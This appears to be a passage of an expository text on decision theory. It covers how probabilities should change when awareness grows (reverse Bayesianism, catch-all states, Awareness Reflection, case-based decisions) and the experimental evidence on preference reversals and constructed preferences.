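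Awareness growth is coming to consider possibilities that one's earlier model left out. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds, using the example of a tenant who has heard that her rent may go up and is deciding whether to buy an apartment. At first she considers two states: her rent goes up, or it stays the same or falls. Then she realizes that her landlord might sell the apartment she rents, which would leave her homeless if she had not bought one. This is expansion, because the new state is incompatible with both old ones. Next she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would affect whether she could afford to own a home. This is refinement, because it divides her existing states into more detailed ones.

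The probabilities of the tenant's two original states added up to 1, so she has to take any probability she gives a sale from them. When she divides a state according to the interest rate, the parts can share that state's probability.

The conservationist's discovery about native plants was a refinement, because "the moth does not eat the cactus" already covered the case in which it eats something else. If she had taken for granted that the moth would never become a pest, the same discovery would have been an expansion. The chemical treatment is a new option, so it adds a row to the table rather than a column. Steele and Stefánsson think their model can probably accommodate new options too, but they do not discuss whether these need special rules.

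### Reverse Bayesianism

The standard rule for learning is conditionalization. When an agent learns that A is true, her new probability for B should equal her old probability for "A and B" divided by her old probability for A. The tenant cannot apply this rule to the possible sale, because she had no probability for it.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Let P be the agent's probabilities before her awareness grows and P⁺ her probabilities afterwards. For any two incompatible events A and B that she had already considered and given a positive probability,

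P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the tenant assigned a probability of 0.6 to a higher rent and 0.4 to the same or a lower rent, and now assigns 0.2 to a sale. The rule requires her to reduce the old probabilities to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. If she later learned that the landlord would not sell, conditionalization would return them to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the rule is called "reverse". The rule does not determine what probability she should assign to a sale. In the cactus example, success and failure remain equally likely, as the rule requires.

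The idea is that a discovery should change only the beliefs it bears on, but a new possibility may bear on how two old ones compare. Steele and Stefánsson describe a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which he had not considered. It is surely rational for him to become less confident that they are having an affair, relative to their just being good friends.

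Refinement can have the same effect. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, a woman knows that her local cinema is showing a French or German film, and thinks it equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that her enjoyment will depend on how difficult the language is. She expects simple language because she knows the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates simple language with thrillers. To add numbers to the example, suppose she is 90% sure that the language is simple, and thinks that 70% of films in simple language are thrillers but only 30% of those in difficult language are. Her probability for a thriller should then be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, which raises the ratio of the probability of a thriller to that of a comedy from 1 to almost 2.

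They also discuss a coin example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side of these coins always shows a lion. You therefore give heads, tails and a lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Reverse Bayesianism requires heads to remain as likely as tails, and also as likely as a lion. Tails and a lion are then still equally likely, so Stonehenge must have a probability of zero, which is absurd.

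Defenders can divide each example into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps the old ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that we have no good reason to assume the second step. This seems right for the film, since the woman already knew what the owner was like and has no new evidence. For the coin, the second step would not help, because conditionalization can never raise a probability from zero.

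Steele and Stefánsson keep a restricted version of the rule. The ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same if the new possibility does not favour either over the other, and the probabilities of A and B are unchanged on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. The tenant's discovery that her landlord might sell should not affect how likely her new neighbours are to be noisy rather than quiet, so that ratio stays fixed. They admit that the restricted version follows logically from its conditions. It describes when the ratios stay the same but gives no independent reason to keep them so. Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction of reverse Bayesianism gives the right results.

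The conservationist therefore has to decide for herself whether the native plants affect the moth's chances against the cactus. If she thinks a moth that eats more kinds of plants is less likely to concentrate on the cactus, she might lower the probability of success to 0.4 and raise that of harmless failure to 0.4. The expected utility of release would then fall to 10, so it would no longer tie with the status quo.

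In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) offers a more permissive rule for agents who become more aware and learn something at the same time. For example, a patient assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to three possible diseases, A, B and C. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants and that his tests rule out the second. He first extends his old probabilities to the variants, perhaps giving each 1/8, and then conditionalizes on not having the second. A, B and the first variant of C now have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, because the news did not rule out any part of either, but C has become less likely relative to both.

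Piermont's rule sets almost no limits on how probabilities change when the evidence is compatible with every possibility the agent had considered and guaranteed by none of them. For example, both thrillers and comedies can be in simple language, but neither has to be. If the woman learned for certain that the film was in simple language, the rule would let her change her probability for a thriller by any amount, except that she could not treat a genre she had ruled out as possible again. Piermont regards such evidence as a paradigm shift and this freedom as an advantage, but it also means that the rule gives the least guidance when the surprise is greatest. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, writes that epistemologists still have no satisfactory account of how probabilities should change in these cases.

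### Catch-all states

Another approach is to list "something else" as a state from the beginning. The tenant's table would have a third column for any other way her landlord might affect where she lives. Suppose she gives this catch-all state a probability of 0.3. When she thinks of the possible sale, she can divide the 0.3 into 0.2 for a sale and 0.1 for whatever remains, and leave her other probabilities unchanged, so she refines her original set of states instead of expanding it.

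*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) uses this approach to defend orthodox Bayesianism. It argues that the theory is particularly well suited to awareness growth, since it entails that all such growth is refinement. It also argues against the view of many philosophers that the theory cannot accommodate awareness growth because it would need catch-all propositions, which they consider defective.

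Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a true catch-all, such as "every other way the world might be". To understand it, she would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, and by assumption she cannot articulate some of them. A catch-all also misdescribes people who don't suspect that they have missed any possibilities. A theorist could add one on their behalf and give it a probability of zero, but this would describe their situation as someone aware of more possibilities sees it, rather than how they reason.

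The doubt about whether catch-alls make sense is weaker for more modest ones, since people reason with vague propositions all the time. As Steele and Stefánsson point out, a cyclist can allow for "some unusual road incident" without deciding whether it will be a collision or a flock of swooping magpies. They accept such catch-alls for agents who suspect they have missed something.

Even if de Canson is right, treating all awareness growth as refinement does not settle what the new probabilities should be. The film example involves refinement with no catch-all, and the probability of a thriller still seems to change.

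### Planning for surprise

Nobody has injected reflective particles into the stratosphere on the scale needed to combat climate change. A policy-maker considering it can be fairly sure it would have side effects she cannot yet describe. She has reason to expect surprises whenever a decision is new or very complex, especially if similar decisions have surprised people before.

She can include a catch-all state in her table, but she then needs a utility for it. Suppose the conservationist, still using her original table, gives "something I haven't thought of" a probability of 0.1, and expects the status quo to be worth 20 in that state too. If k is her utility for releasing the moth in that state, release scores

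0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × k

which is higher than 20 as long as k is above −250. If she doubles the probability of a surprise to 0.2, k only has to be above −100. A cautious person who refuses to release the moth may therefore still be maximizing expected utility, because she expects the surprises to be very bad.

In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their theory to agents who know there may be outcomes they haven't thought of. If such an agent's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, she acts as if she were maximizing expected utility and had assigned a utility to the unknown outcome. We can infer that utility from her choices. Karni and Vierø interpret it as her general attitude to surprises. Steele and Stefánsson think that this utility can also be based on evidence. A policy-maker might expect the unknown effects of a new technology to be harmful because many earlier technologies had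 harmful effects that nobody foresaw. This is reasonable, but she has to decide which earlier technologies are relevant.

Steele and Stefánsson describe a test that Piermont proposed in 2017 to detect whether someone expects her awareness to grow. The person chooses between plans of the form "if this happens, do that". If she thought she had considered everything, she would have no reason to pay to postpone her choice, because she could already choose a plan that covered anything she might learn. So if she pays to postpone even though every plan she can think of is available, she expects to think of something new.

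### Awareness Reflection

Although an agent cannot predict what she will become aware of, she may be able to predict how it will affect her other beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle for this called Awareness Reflection. If the only thing that will happen between now and some later time is that she becomes more aware, her probability for an event now should equal the probability she expects to have then. In symbols,

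P(A | her later probabilities will be P⁺) = P⁺(A)

The reasoning is that her later self will be as rational and well informed as she is now, and more aware. So if she expects to be less confident of something later, she should be less confident of it now.

Awareness Reflection is a weaker requirement than reverse Bayesianism. Suppose someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives sun and cloud a probability of 0.4 each and leaves 0.2 for some kind of weather she hasn't thought of. She expects that once she thinks of it, her probabilities for sun and cloud will be either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, and she considers these equally likely. The average is 0.4 for each, matching her current probabilities, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection. But she is certain that one will become three times as likely as the other, which reverse Bayesianism forbids.

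Steele and Stefánsson support it with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a money pump made up of bets, each of which the agent considers fair. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her probability for sun will be 0.3 once she is more aware. Even on the assumption that it will be 0.3, however, her probability for sun is now 0.4. A bookmaker sells her three bets at prices that match her probabilities:

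- $20 for a bet that pays $100 if her later probability is 0.3 and it is sunny
- $20 for a bet that pays $40 if her later probability is not 0.3
- $5 for a bet that pays $10 if her later probability is 0.3

She has paid $45. If her later probability is not 0.3, she collects $40 and has lost $5. If it is 0.3, she collects $10, and the bookmaker pays her $30, which she now considers a fair price, for a bet that will pay him $100 if it is sunny. If it is sunny, the $100 she wins on the first bet goes to him. Either way, she has received $40 in total and has again lost $5.

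The argument requires her to have probabilities for her own future beliefs, and to be certain that only greater awareness will change them. She might have no reason to defer to her later self if a drug or a transformative experience had also affected her judgement. The principle also doesn't help people who don't suspect they are missing anything. For people who do, it requires their present beliefs to match their expected future beliefs, but it doesn't determine how probable a surprise is.

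### How likely is something new?

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to an unknown species. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, adapts their methods to decision theory. An agent who can't name the things she has yet to encounter can still have beliefs about whether the next one will be new, or the same as one she has met before. Schipper shows what her preferences between bets must be like for her beliefs to follow certain formulas. If she has made T observations and found k different kinds of thing, of which kind j has turned up n times, then

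probability that the next is new = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

probability that the next is of kind j = (n − α) / (T + θ)

A higher θ means she expects more novelty to begin with. A higher α, which must be at least 0 and less than 1, means each new kind she finds more strongly raises her expectation of finding another.

Suppose the conservationist has records of ten releases of imported insects. Six had one kind of result, three had another and one had a third. If α is 0.5 and θ is 1, the probability that the next release will have a new kind of result is (0.5 × 3 + 1) / 11, or about 0.23. The three known results have probabilities of 0.5, 0.23 and 0.05. Setting α to 0 and θ to 1 gives a rule that goes back to Augustus De Morgan in 1838. Under that rule, the probability of a new result is 1/11, or about 0.09. Both versions satisfy reverse Bayesianism.

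These formulas give her a principled probability for the catch-all state, and Schipper shows how to derive α and θ from an agent's choices. But they assume that each observation comes about in a similar way, so that only the number of times each kind has appeared matters. The ten insects may be a poor guide to an eleventh that eats different plants in a different climate. The formulas also don't indicate how good or bad the new result will be.

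Experience may also fail to reveal what an agent has missed. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models agents who are unsure how their actions cause outcomes and revise their beliefs after seeing what happens. In one example, a colonial governor in India offered a bounty for dead cobras. Local people began breeding cobras to collect it, many escaped, and the number of cobras rose sharply. None of the causal models the governor considered possible could explain this, so he had to adopt a new one. In another example, members of an imaginary tribe perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so they never find out they are wrong.

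Halpern and colleagues call the tribe's situation a steady state. The ritual is the best thing to do given what the members believe, and its results never conflict with those beliefs. An agent can therefore maximize expected utility forever with a badly incomplete model. Even an agent who gets surprising evidence may never settle on correct beliefs. We can interpret the governor as unaware that people might breed snakes, but the theorist must still fix a complete list of variables and possible causal models in advance, even if the agent doesn't have one.

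### Deciding from past cases

A more radical response is to do without states altogether. In the case-based decision theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), an agent judges an act by how well it worked in similar situations in the past. If she faces problem p, the value of act a is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r)

The sum covers every case in her memory in which she faced a problem q, chose a and got the result r. The function s measures how similar q is to the present problem, and u is the utility of r. She chooses the act with the highest total. She does not need probabilities or a list of what might happen.

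Suppose the conservationist remembers four cases. Releasing an insect wiped out a weed (utility 100, similarity 0.5), and releasing another animal created a new pest (utility −150, similarity 0.2). She has also uprooted cactus by hand twice, each time with a utility of 20 and a similarity of 0.9. Releasing an animal scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × (−150) = 20. Uprooting scores 2 × 0.9 × 20 = 36. The chemical scores 0 because she has never tried it. She therefore continues to uproot the cactus.

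Zero serves as an aspiration level here, much as in Simon's account of satisficing. If she is disappointed by anything below 50, she can subtract 50 from each utility. Release then scores 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × (−200) = −15, uprooting scores 2 × 0.9 × (−30) = −54, and the chemical still scores 0. The other acts have disappointed her, so she now tries the chemical.

The theory replaces assumptions about states with assumptions about similarity. If the conservationist raised the similarity of the successful release from 0.5 to 0.9, release would score 60 in the first calculation and beat uprooting. Yet it may be no easier for her to judge how similar two ecosystems are than to estimate a probability. An act's record can also be misleading. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, note that the theory evaluates any two acts on completely different sets of cases. The case of the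 animal that became a pest therefore counts only against releasing the moth, even if the conservationist could learn something from it about the risks of chemicals.

In later work, Gilboa and Schmeidler call it "not very plausible" to give every untried act a value of zero. A buyer would then be as likely to choose a house in an unfamiliar neighbourhood as one in a neighbourhood she knows, and would ignore a manufacturer's record when considering its new product. They therefore also take into account how similar the acts are, which makes the theory more realistic but requires more judgements of similarity. The agent still needs a list of acts, since the chemical gets a score only after someone has thought of it.

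Case-based decisions need not conflict with expected utility theory in the long run. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) studies an agent who faces the same problem repeatedly and adjusts her aspiration level. If her aspirations are realistic but ambitious enough to keep her trying other acts, she will almost certainly end up choosing only acts that maximize expected utility. This works for decisions that an agent can repeat many times, but the conservationist may not be able to try again after accidentally introducing a pest.

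## Evidence that preferences are constructed when people are asked for them

In the earlier examples, the conservationist sometimes lacked an option or a state, but she always knew how much each outcome was worth to her. Real people may not always know this. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have found that people can rank the same two options in opposite orders depending on how they are asked. This suggests that people work out some preferences only when they need an answer.

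### Three umpires

In 1990 the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler compared three views of preference to three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, quotes the passage, which gives these views:

- People have preferences in the way they have a body temperature, and report them as well as they can, possibly with some bias.
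- People know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table.
- People commonly construct their preferences in the process of answering.

Expected utility theory can allow for biased reports, because the agent still has a ranking to maximize even if an experimenter has trouble measuring it. But if people construct their preferences, there may be no ranking until someone asks for one, and a different question might have produced a different ranking. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence best fitted the view that preferences are constructed.

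Slovic argues that people construct their preferences when asked for them, rather than reading them off a "master list", when choices are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those between jobs, homes or surgical treatments. People don't need to construct a preference for $10 over $5.

### Description and procedure invariance

Two requirements follow from the idea that a person has one ranking of her options. Description invariance requires her preference to stay the same when the options are described in a different but equivalent way. A patient who accepts an operation when told it has a 90% chance of survival should also accept it when told it has a 10% chance of death. Procedure invariance requires equivalent ways of eliciting a preference to give the same ordering. A person who chooses A over B should also put a higher price on A than on B.

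To find out which of two stones is heavier, we can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weigh each one separately on a scale. If the instruments work, both methods give the same result. Choosing between two options is like using the balance, and putting a price on each is like using the scale.

A utility function assigns one number to each option. If a person ranks A above B when she chooses and B above A when she sets prices, no single utility function fits both rankings, because u(A) would have to be both higher and lower than u(B). A theorist could give her one utility function for choosing and another for pricing, but expected utility theory has no rule for which one she should maximize. Measured utilities can also depend on how the question is asked. The conservationist's utility of 20 for a thriving cactus came from a lottery that she considered equally good. If her answer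 to an equivalent question had implied a utility of 40, she would release the moth only if its chance of success were above 0.4, rather than 0.2.

### The Las Vegas experiment

In 1968 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while the prices they set depended mainly on the amounts of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) used this difference to produce contradictory answers in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They paired bets offering a high chance of a modest prize with long shots at a bigger one. In three experiments, people who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern that is the standard preference reversal.

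The participants were students in a laboratory, so the researchers repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, report the results of 53 complete games by 44 volunteers, including seven who worked as dealers in the city. A professional dealer ran the game, and the players bought chips with their own money. One pair of bets was:

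- Likely bet: an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- Long shot: a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

The average payoffs are the same:

Likely bet: (11/12) × 12 − (1/12) × 24 = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

Long shot: (2/12) × 79 − (10/12) × 5 = 158/12 − 50/12 = 9 chips

Expected utility theory allows a person to prefer the likely bet, perhaps because she dislikes risk, or the long shot, perhaps because she enjoys it. But she should also put a higher price on the bet she prefers.

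Each player first chose one bet from each of ten pairs like this one and ten pairs of unfavourable bets, and played the bets they chose. Later they saw all 40 bets again, one at a time, and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each favourable one. A roulette wheel then determined the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least the stated price, the player sold the bet at the offered price, and otherwise they played it.

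This method gives players a reason to be honest. Suppose a bet is worth 9 chips to a player. If she asks for 12 and the dealer offers 10, she has to play the bet when she could have had 10 chips. If she asks for 6 and the dealer offers 7, she sells it for less than it is worth to her. She avoids both mistakes by asking for exactly 9.

In the pair above, players chose the two bets about equally often, but they gave the long shot a higher price about 88% of the time. Of those who chose the likely bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. The results for all ten favourable pairs were similar:

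| | Priced the long shot higher | Priced the likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likely bet (229 cases) | 185 (81%) | 44 (19%) |
| Chose the long shot (255 cases) | 230 (90%) | 25 (10%) |

Carelessness should produce reversals in both directions, but players who chose the likely bet contradicted themselves eight times as often as those who chose the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic conclude that no reasonable assumption about error rates can explain this difference.

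The unfavourable bets help to rule out two other explanations: that players asked for too much because they were used to bargaining, or because they wanted to play the bets rather than sell them. Each unfavourable bet mirrored a favourable one, so the long shot now had a small chance of a large loss. Either motive would have raised the long shot's price, making the predicted reversal less likely. But in 76% of the 112 cases in which players chose the long shot, they later priced it below the other bet, which usually meant they would pay more to get rid of it. The researchers excluded 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly because the player had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one, which makes this evidence somewhat weaker.

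A player who persists in a reversal is vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose she values the long shot at 15 chips and the likely bet at 10, but would choose the likely bet over the long shot. The dealer sells her the long shot for 15 chips, lets her exchange it for the likely bet, and then buys the likely bet back for 10. She has lost 5 chips without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this to some of their participants in 1971.

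### Attempts to remove the effect

Many economists were sceptical. The Las Vegas experiment used real money, but the chips were worth only 5 or 10 cents in 50 of the 53 games. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, describes experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Grether and Plott listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, including that the experimenters had been psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. They gave participants stronger incentives, controlled for changes in income and for the order of the tasks, let people say they were indifferent, tested for bargaining habits and had economists run the sessions. Participants still commonly reversed their preferences.

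In 1982 Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs and made the two bets in a pair differ in average payoff, so that contradictions would cost participants more. A substantial share of participants still reversed. Robert Reilly placed the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses, which made reversals somewhat less frequent but did not eliminate them. More recently, in Chicago Booth's *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better*, Thaler and Alex Imas wrote that they knew of no published laboratory finding that researchers had overturned simply by raising the stakes, say from $10 to $100.

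Markets had more effect, but only under certain conditions. Marc Knez and Vernon Smith let participants trade the bets with one another and still found reversals. So did Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien, who turned inconsistent participants into money pumps. Slovic reports that Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu in 1990, and James Cox and Grether a few years later, eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) describe Cox and Grether's result more cautiously, as a reduction in how often reversals occurred. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) compared market and non-market settings to find out why behaviour differed between them.

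Experience can make people's choices and prices more consistent even without a market. In Kim and Hoffman's *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, participants watched the experimenters play the lotteries before they made any decisions. Those who chose the likely bet then priced it higher, on average, than the long shot. The standard reversal became less common, though it was still more common than the opposite one.

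So the effect is found beyond the first experiments, but it can be avoided. Traders who face the same bets repeatedly and lose money through inconsistency may behave as expected utility theory predicts. But people choose a career or a surgical treatment only a few times, and nobody exploits their contradictions for money, so they lack the same pressure to be consistent.

### What goes wrong in a reversal

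A reversal might mean that a person's preferences are intransitive. Suppose she chooses the likely bet over the long shot but prices the long shot at 15 chips and the likely bet at 10. If procedure invariance holds, she is indifferent between each bet and the price she gives it. She then prefers the likely bet to the long shot, considers the long shot as good as 15 chips, prefers 15 chips to 10, and considers 10 chips as good as the likely bet, which violates transitivity. If procedure invariance fails, her preferences may be transitive, and one or both of her prices may disagree with her choices.

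Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations by adding a sum of money between the two prices. In the example, they might ask her to choose between each bet and 12 chips for certain. Her answers reveal the source of the reversal:

| Long shot or 12 chips? | Likely bet or 12 chips? | Source of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 12 chips | Intransitive choices |
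| 12 chips | 12 chips | Long shot priced too high |
| Long shot | Likely bet | Likely bet priced too low |
| 12 chips | Likely bet | Both prices wrong |

Someone may price the long shot at 15 chips, for instance, but choose 12 chips over it. If she also chooses 12 chips over the likely bet, which she priced at 10, her choices are transitive, since she prefers 12 chips to the likely bet and the likely bet to the long shot.

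Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals, about the usual rate. Only 10% of the reversals came from intransitive choices, and the other 90% came from violations of procedure invariance. Overpricing the long shot alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals. Raphael Bostic, Richard Herrnstein and Duncan Luce reached similar conclusions in the same year using a somewhat different method.

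Some economists had tried to explain reversals by giving up expected utility theory's independence axiom. Others gave up transitivity, as in regret theory, where how much a person likes an option depends on what she would miss by rejecting the alternative. Tversky and colleagues conclude that neither change adequately explains the effect. A theory can drop either axiom and still assume that a person has one set of preferences however she is asked about them, and the experiment casts doubt on that assumption.

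"Overpriced" here means only that the person's price was higher than her choices implied. Either her prices or her choices could misrepresent what she really wants.

### Anchors, scales and reasons

Lichtenstein and Slovic's original explanation was anchoring and adjustment. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts with the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards to allow for the chance of winning and the possible loss. People adjust too little, so the price stays too close to the starting point. For the long shot in Las Vegas, a player would start at 79 chips and have to come down by 70 to reach the average payoff, whereas for the likely bet she would start at 12 and come down by only 3. When a bet is unattractive, she starts with the possible loss instead, which explains why players were so keen to get rid of the unfavourable long shots.

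A broader explanation, scale compatibility, is that people give more weight to a feature of an option if it is on the same scale as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, but probabilities are not, so turning a probability into part of a price takes extra mental work. If this is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky tested this in 1990 with six pairs of bets, three with cash prizes and three with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. The rate of reversals was 41% for the cash bets and 24% for the others. Compatibility therefore seems to be a major cause, but the remaining 24% must have had some other source.

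The same explanation predicts preference reversals even when the options involve no risk. Tversky and colleagues asked people to choose between receiving $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and 74% chose the earlier payment. When they stated the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75% put a higher price on the later one. More than half of the participants reversed. Uncertainty about probabilities cannot explain this result, because every payment was certain.

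In 1989 David Schkade and Eric Johnson also collected direct evidence of what people look at. They hid the details of each bet on a computer screen so that they could record how long participants spent on the payoffs and the probabilities. When people reversed their preferences, they had spent a larger share of their time on payoffs while pricing than while choosing, but there was little difference when they did not reverse.

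Choices may be distorted as well. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic proposed in 1988 that the most important feature of an option gets more weight when people choose than when they match options, which means adjusting one of them until the two are equally good. They called this the prominence effect. In one problem, about 600 people a year die in traffic accidents, and a ministry is considering two safety programmes:

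| | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

X costs $43 million more than Y and prevents 70 more deaths, or about $614,000 per additional death prevented. When people chose between the programmes, 67% favoured X. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled it in so that the programmes would be equally attractive. If someone wrote $30 million for the missing cost of X, for example, her answer implied that she would prefer Y when X cost its actual $55 million. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for X.

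Different people did the two tasks, so nobody directly contradicted herself, but differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap between 67% and 4%. Slovic suggests that "it saves more lives" is a good enough reason for a choice and easy to defend to others. But filling in a missing cost requires deciding how much money a life is worth. Pricing a bet is also a form of matching, so reversals between gambles may occur partly because probability is prominent in choices.

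Both effects can arise in decisions about public policy. In 1993, Julie Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and to put a cash value on each. They predicted that people would choose the air, because there are nobler reasons for doing so, but put a higher price on the computer, because people are used to seeing computers with a price tag. Of the respondents, 41% did both. Economists who ask people in surveys how much they would pay for a cleaner environment may therefore get a different ranking from the one the same people would give in a vote.

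### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Preference reversals depend on comparing two procedures, but Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2003 that prices can also vary widely within a single procedure. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median gave prices 57% to 107% higher, depending on the product, than students with numbers below it.

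Yet more than 95% of the students were willing to pay more for a keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one. Ariely and his colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness. The first price depends on an arbitrary influence, and people then set later prices that are consistent with it. If so, an economist could observe orderly behaviour, such as people buying less when the price rises, even if those people had no stable valuations.

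Later experiments cast doubt on the size of the effect. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used the same method in 2012 and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people state how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Coherent arbitrariness is therefore weaker evidence for construction than preference reversals, which have persisted despite many attempts to eliminate them.

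### Preferences that shift towards a choice

Expected utility theory treats utilities as inputs and the choice as the output. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, found that the choice also influences the utilities. They asked 28 students to imagine looking for a job in marketing and to rate features such as a cubicle or a short commute from −5 (highly undesirable) to +5 (highly desirable). The students also rated how much weight they would give to the office, commute, salary and holidays.

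Participants then chose between two jobs. One had a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 less than the industry average of $40,000 and offered little holiday. The other paid $800 more than the average and had better holidays, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. Immediately after choosing, participants rated the features again.

The ratings had shifted in favour of the chosen job. The average combined score for how well the ratings supported the student's choice rose from 0.41 to 0.95. The average weight of the features that counted against the choice fell from 5.7 to about 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8. For example, students who chose the better-paid job tended to mind the cubicle less and care more about the salary than before. When the students rated the features again a week later for other possible jobs, the combined score was 0.10, not significantly different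 from its starting value.

Several earlier experiments had found that most of the shift in how people evaluate the features happens before they decide, which suggests that it is not just rationalization after the fact. The researchers explain the shift as constraint satisfaction, a process in which the evaluations of the features and the emerging decision influence each other until one option is clearly ahead. This process makes difficult choices easier, and it could also explain why a purchase looks less attractive after people take it home.

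In a second experiment, 82 students chose between the same two jobs and then between two others. The ratings returned to their original level within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups, but not in the group that had chosen the better-paid job in the first pair.

One weakness is that the first questionnaire asked about a cubicle in general, while the one after the choice asked about a cubicle at a particular company. A student might reasonably mind the cubicle less there because the job also paid more. Simon and colleagues reply that this would not explain why all the features shifted in the predicted direction. Another weakness is that the jobs were imaginary, so the students had nothing at stake.

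The shifts strengthened the students' existing preferences and did not reverse them. The shifts faded quickly, which suggests that people construct part of a preference for the decision at hand, but also that the ratings had something fairly stable to return to.

### Bias or construction

The reversals are hard to reconcile with the view that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table, but easier to reconcile with the view that people have preferences and report them badly. *Preference Reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2015) found that choices involved in reversals took longer than others, and explains the pattern by imprecise evaluations of the bets combined with overpricing of long shots. On this account, a person may well have an underlying preference, though an imprecise one.

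Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets with the same average payoff, so a modest bias was enough to change which bet people ranked higher. If the likely bet had been worth 50 chips on average and the long shot 9, most players would presumably have chosen the likely bet and also priced it higher. The results are therefore evidence against a complete ranking that stays the same under every procedure, but people may still have stable preferences between options that differ more in value.

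When options are close or unfamiliar, it is unclear which answer a decision-maker should trust. The ministry could follow people's choices and pay for Programme X, or follow their matching answers and save $43 million a year. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed in 1993 that people who design surveys about the environment should act as architects, helping respondents to break a complex value into parts and build a defensible answer. This is sensible if respondents have no earlier preference, but it might replace one they do have. The market experiments do not settle whether such preferences exist, because repeated trading may have helped people to discover what they already preferred, or may only have taught them to give consistent answers.

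## Whether stable preferences lie behind inconsistent answers

Someone with a stable ranking of options could still give the inconsistent answers seen in preference reversals. She may not yet have found out what she prefers. Her answers may be only rough measurements of her preferences. Or she may know what she wants but make a mistake in working out which option provides it. If one of these explanations is right, a defender of expected utility theory can still assume a single ranking and attribute the inconsistency to how people report their preferences or act on them.

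### The discovered preference hypothesis

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to take care before they can act on them. Plott thought that people who are new to a task choose impulsively. As they repeat it for real stakes, their choices become more stable and start to reflect their goals. Eventually they also take into account that other people are choosing rationally, which matters in markets. On this view, a gambler who has never priced a bet is still at the impulsive stage, and her reversals reveal little about what she wants.

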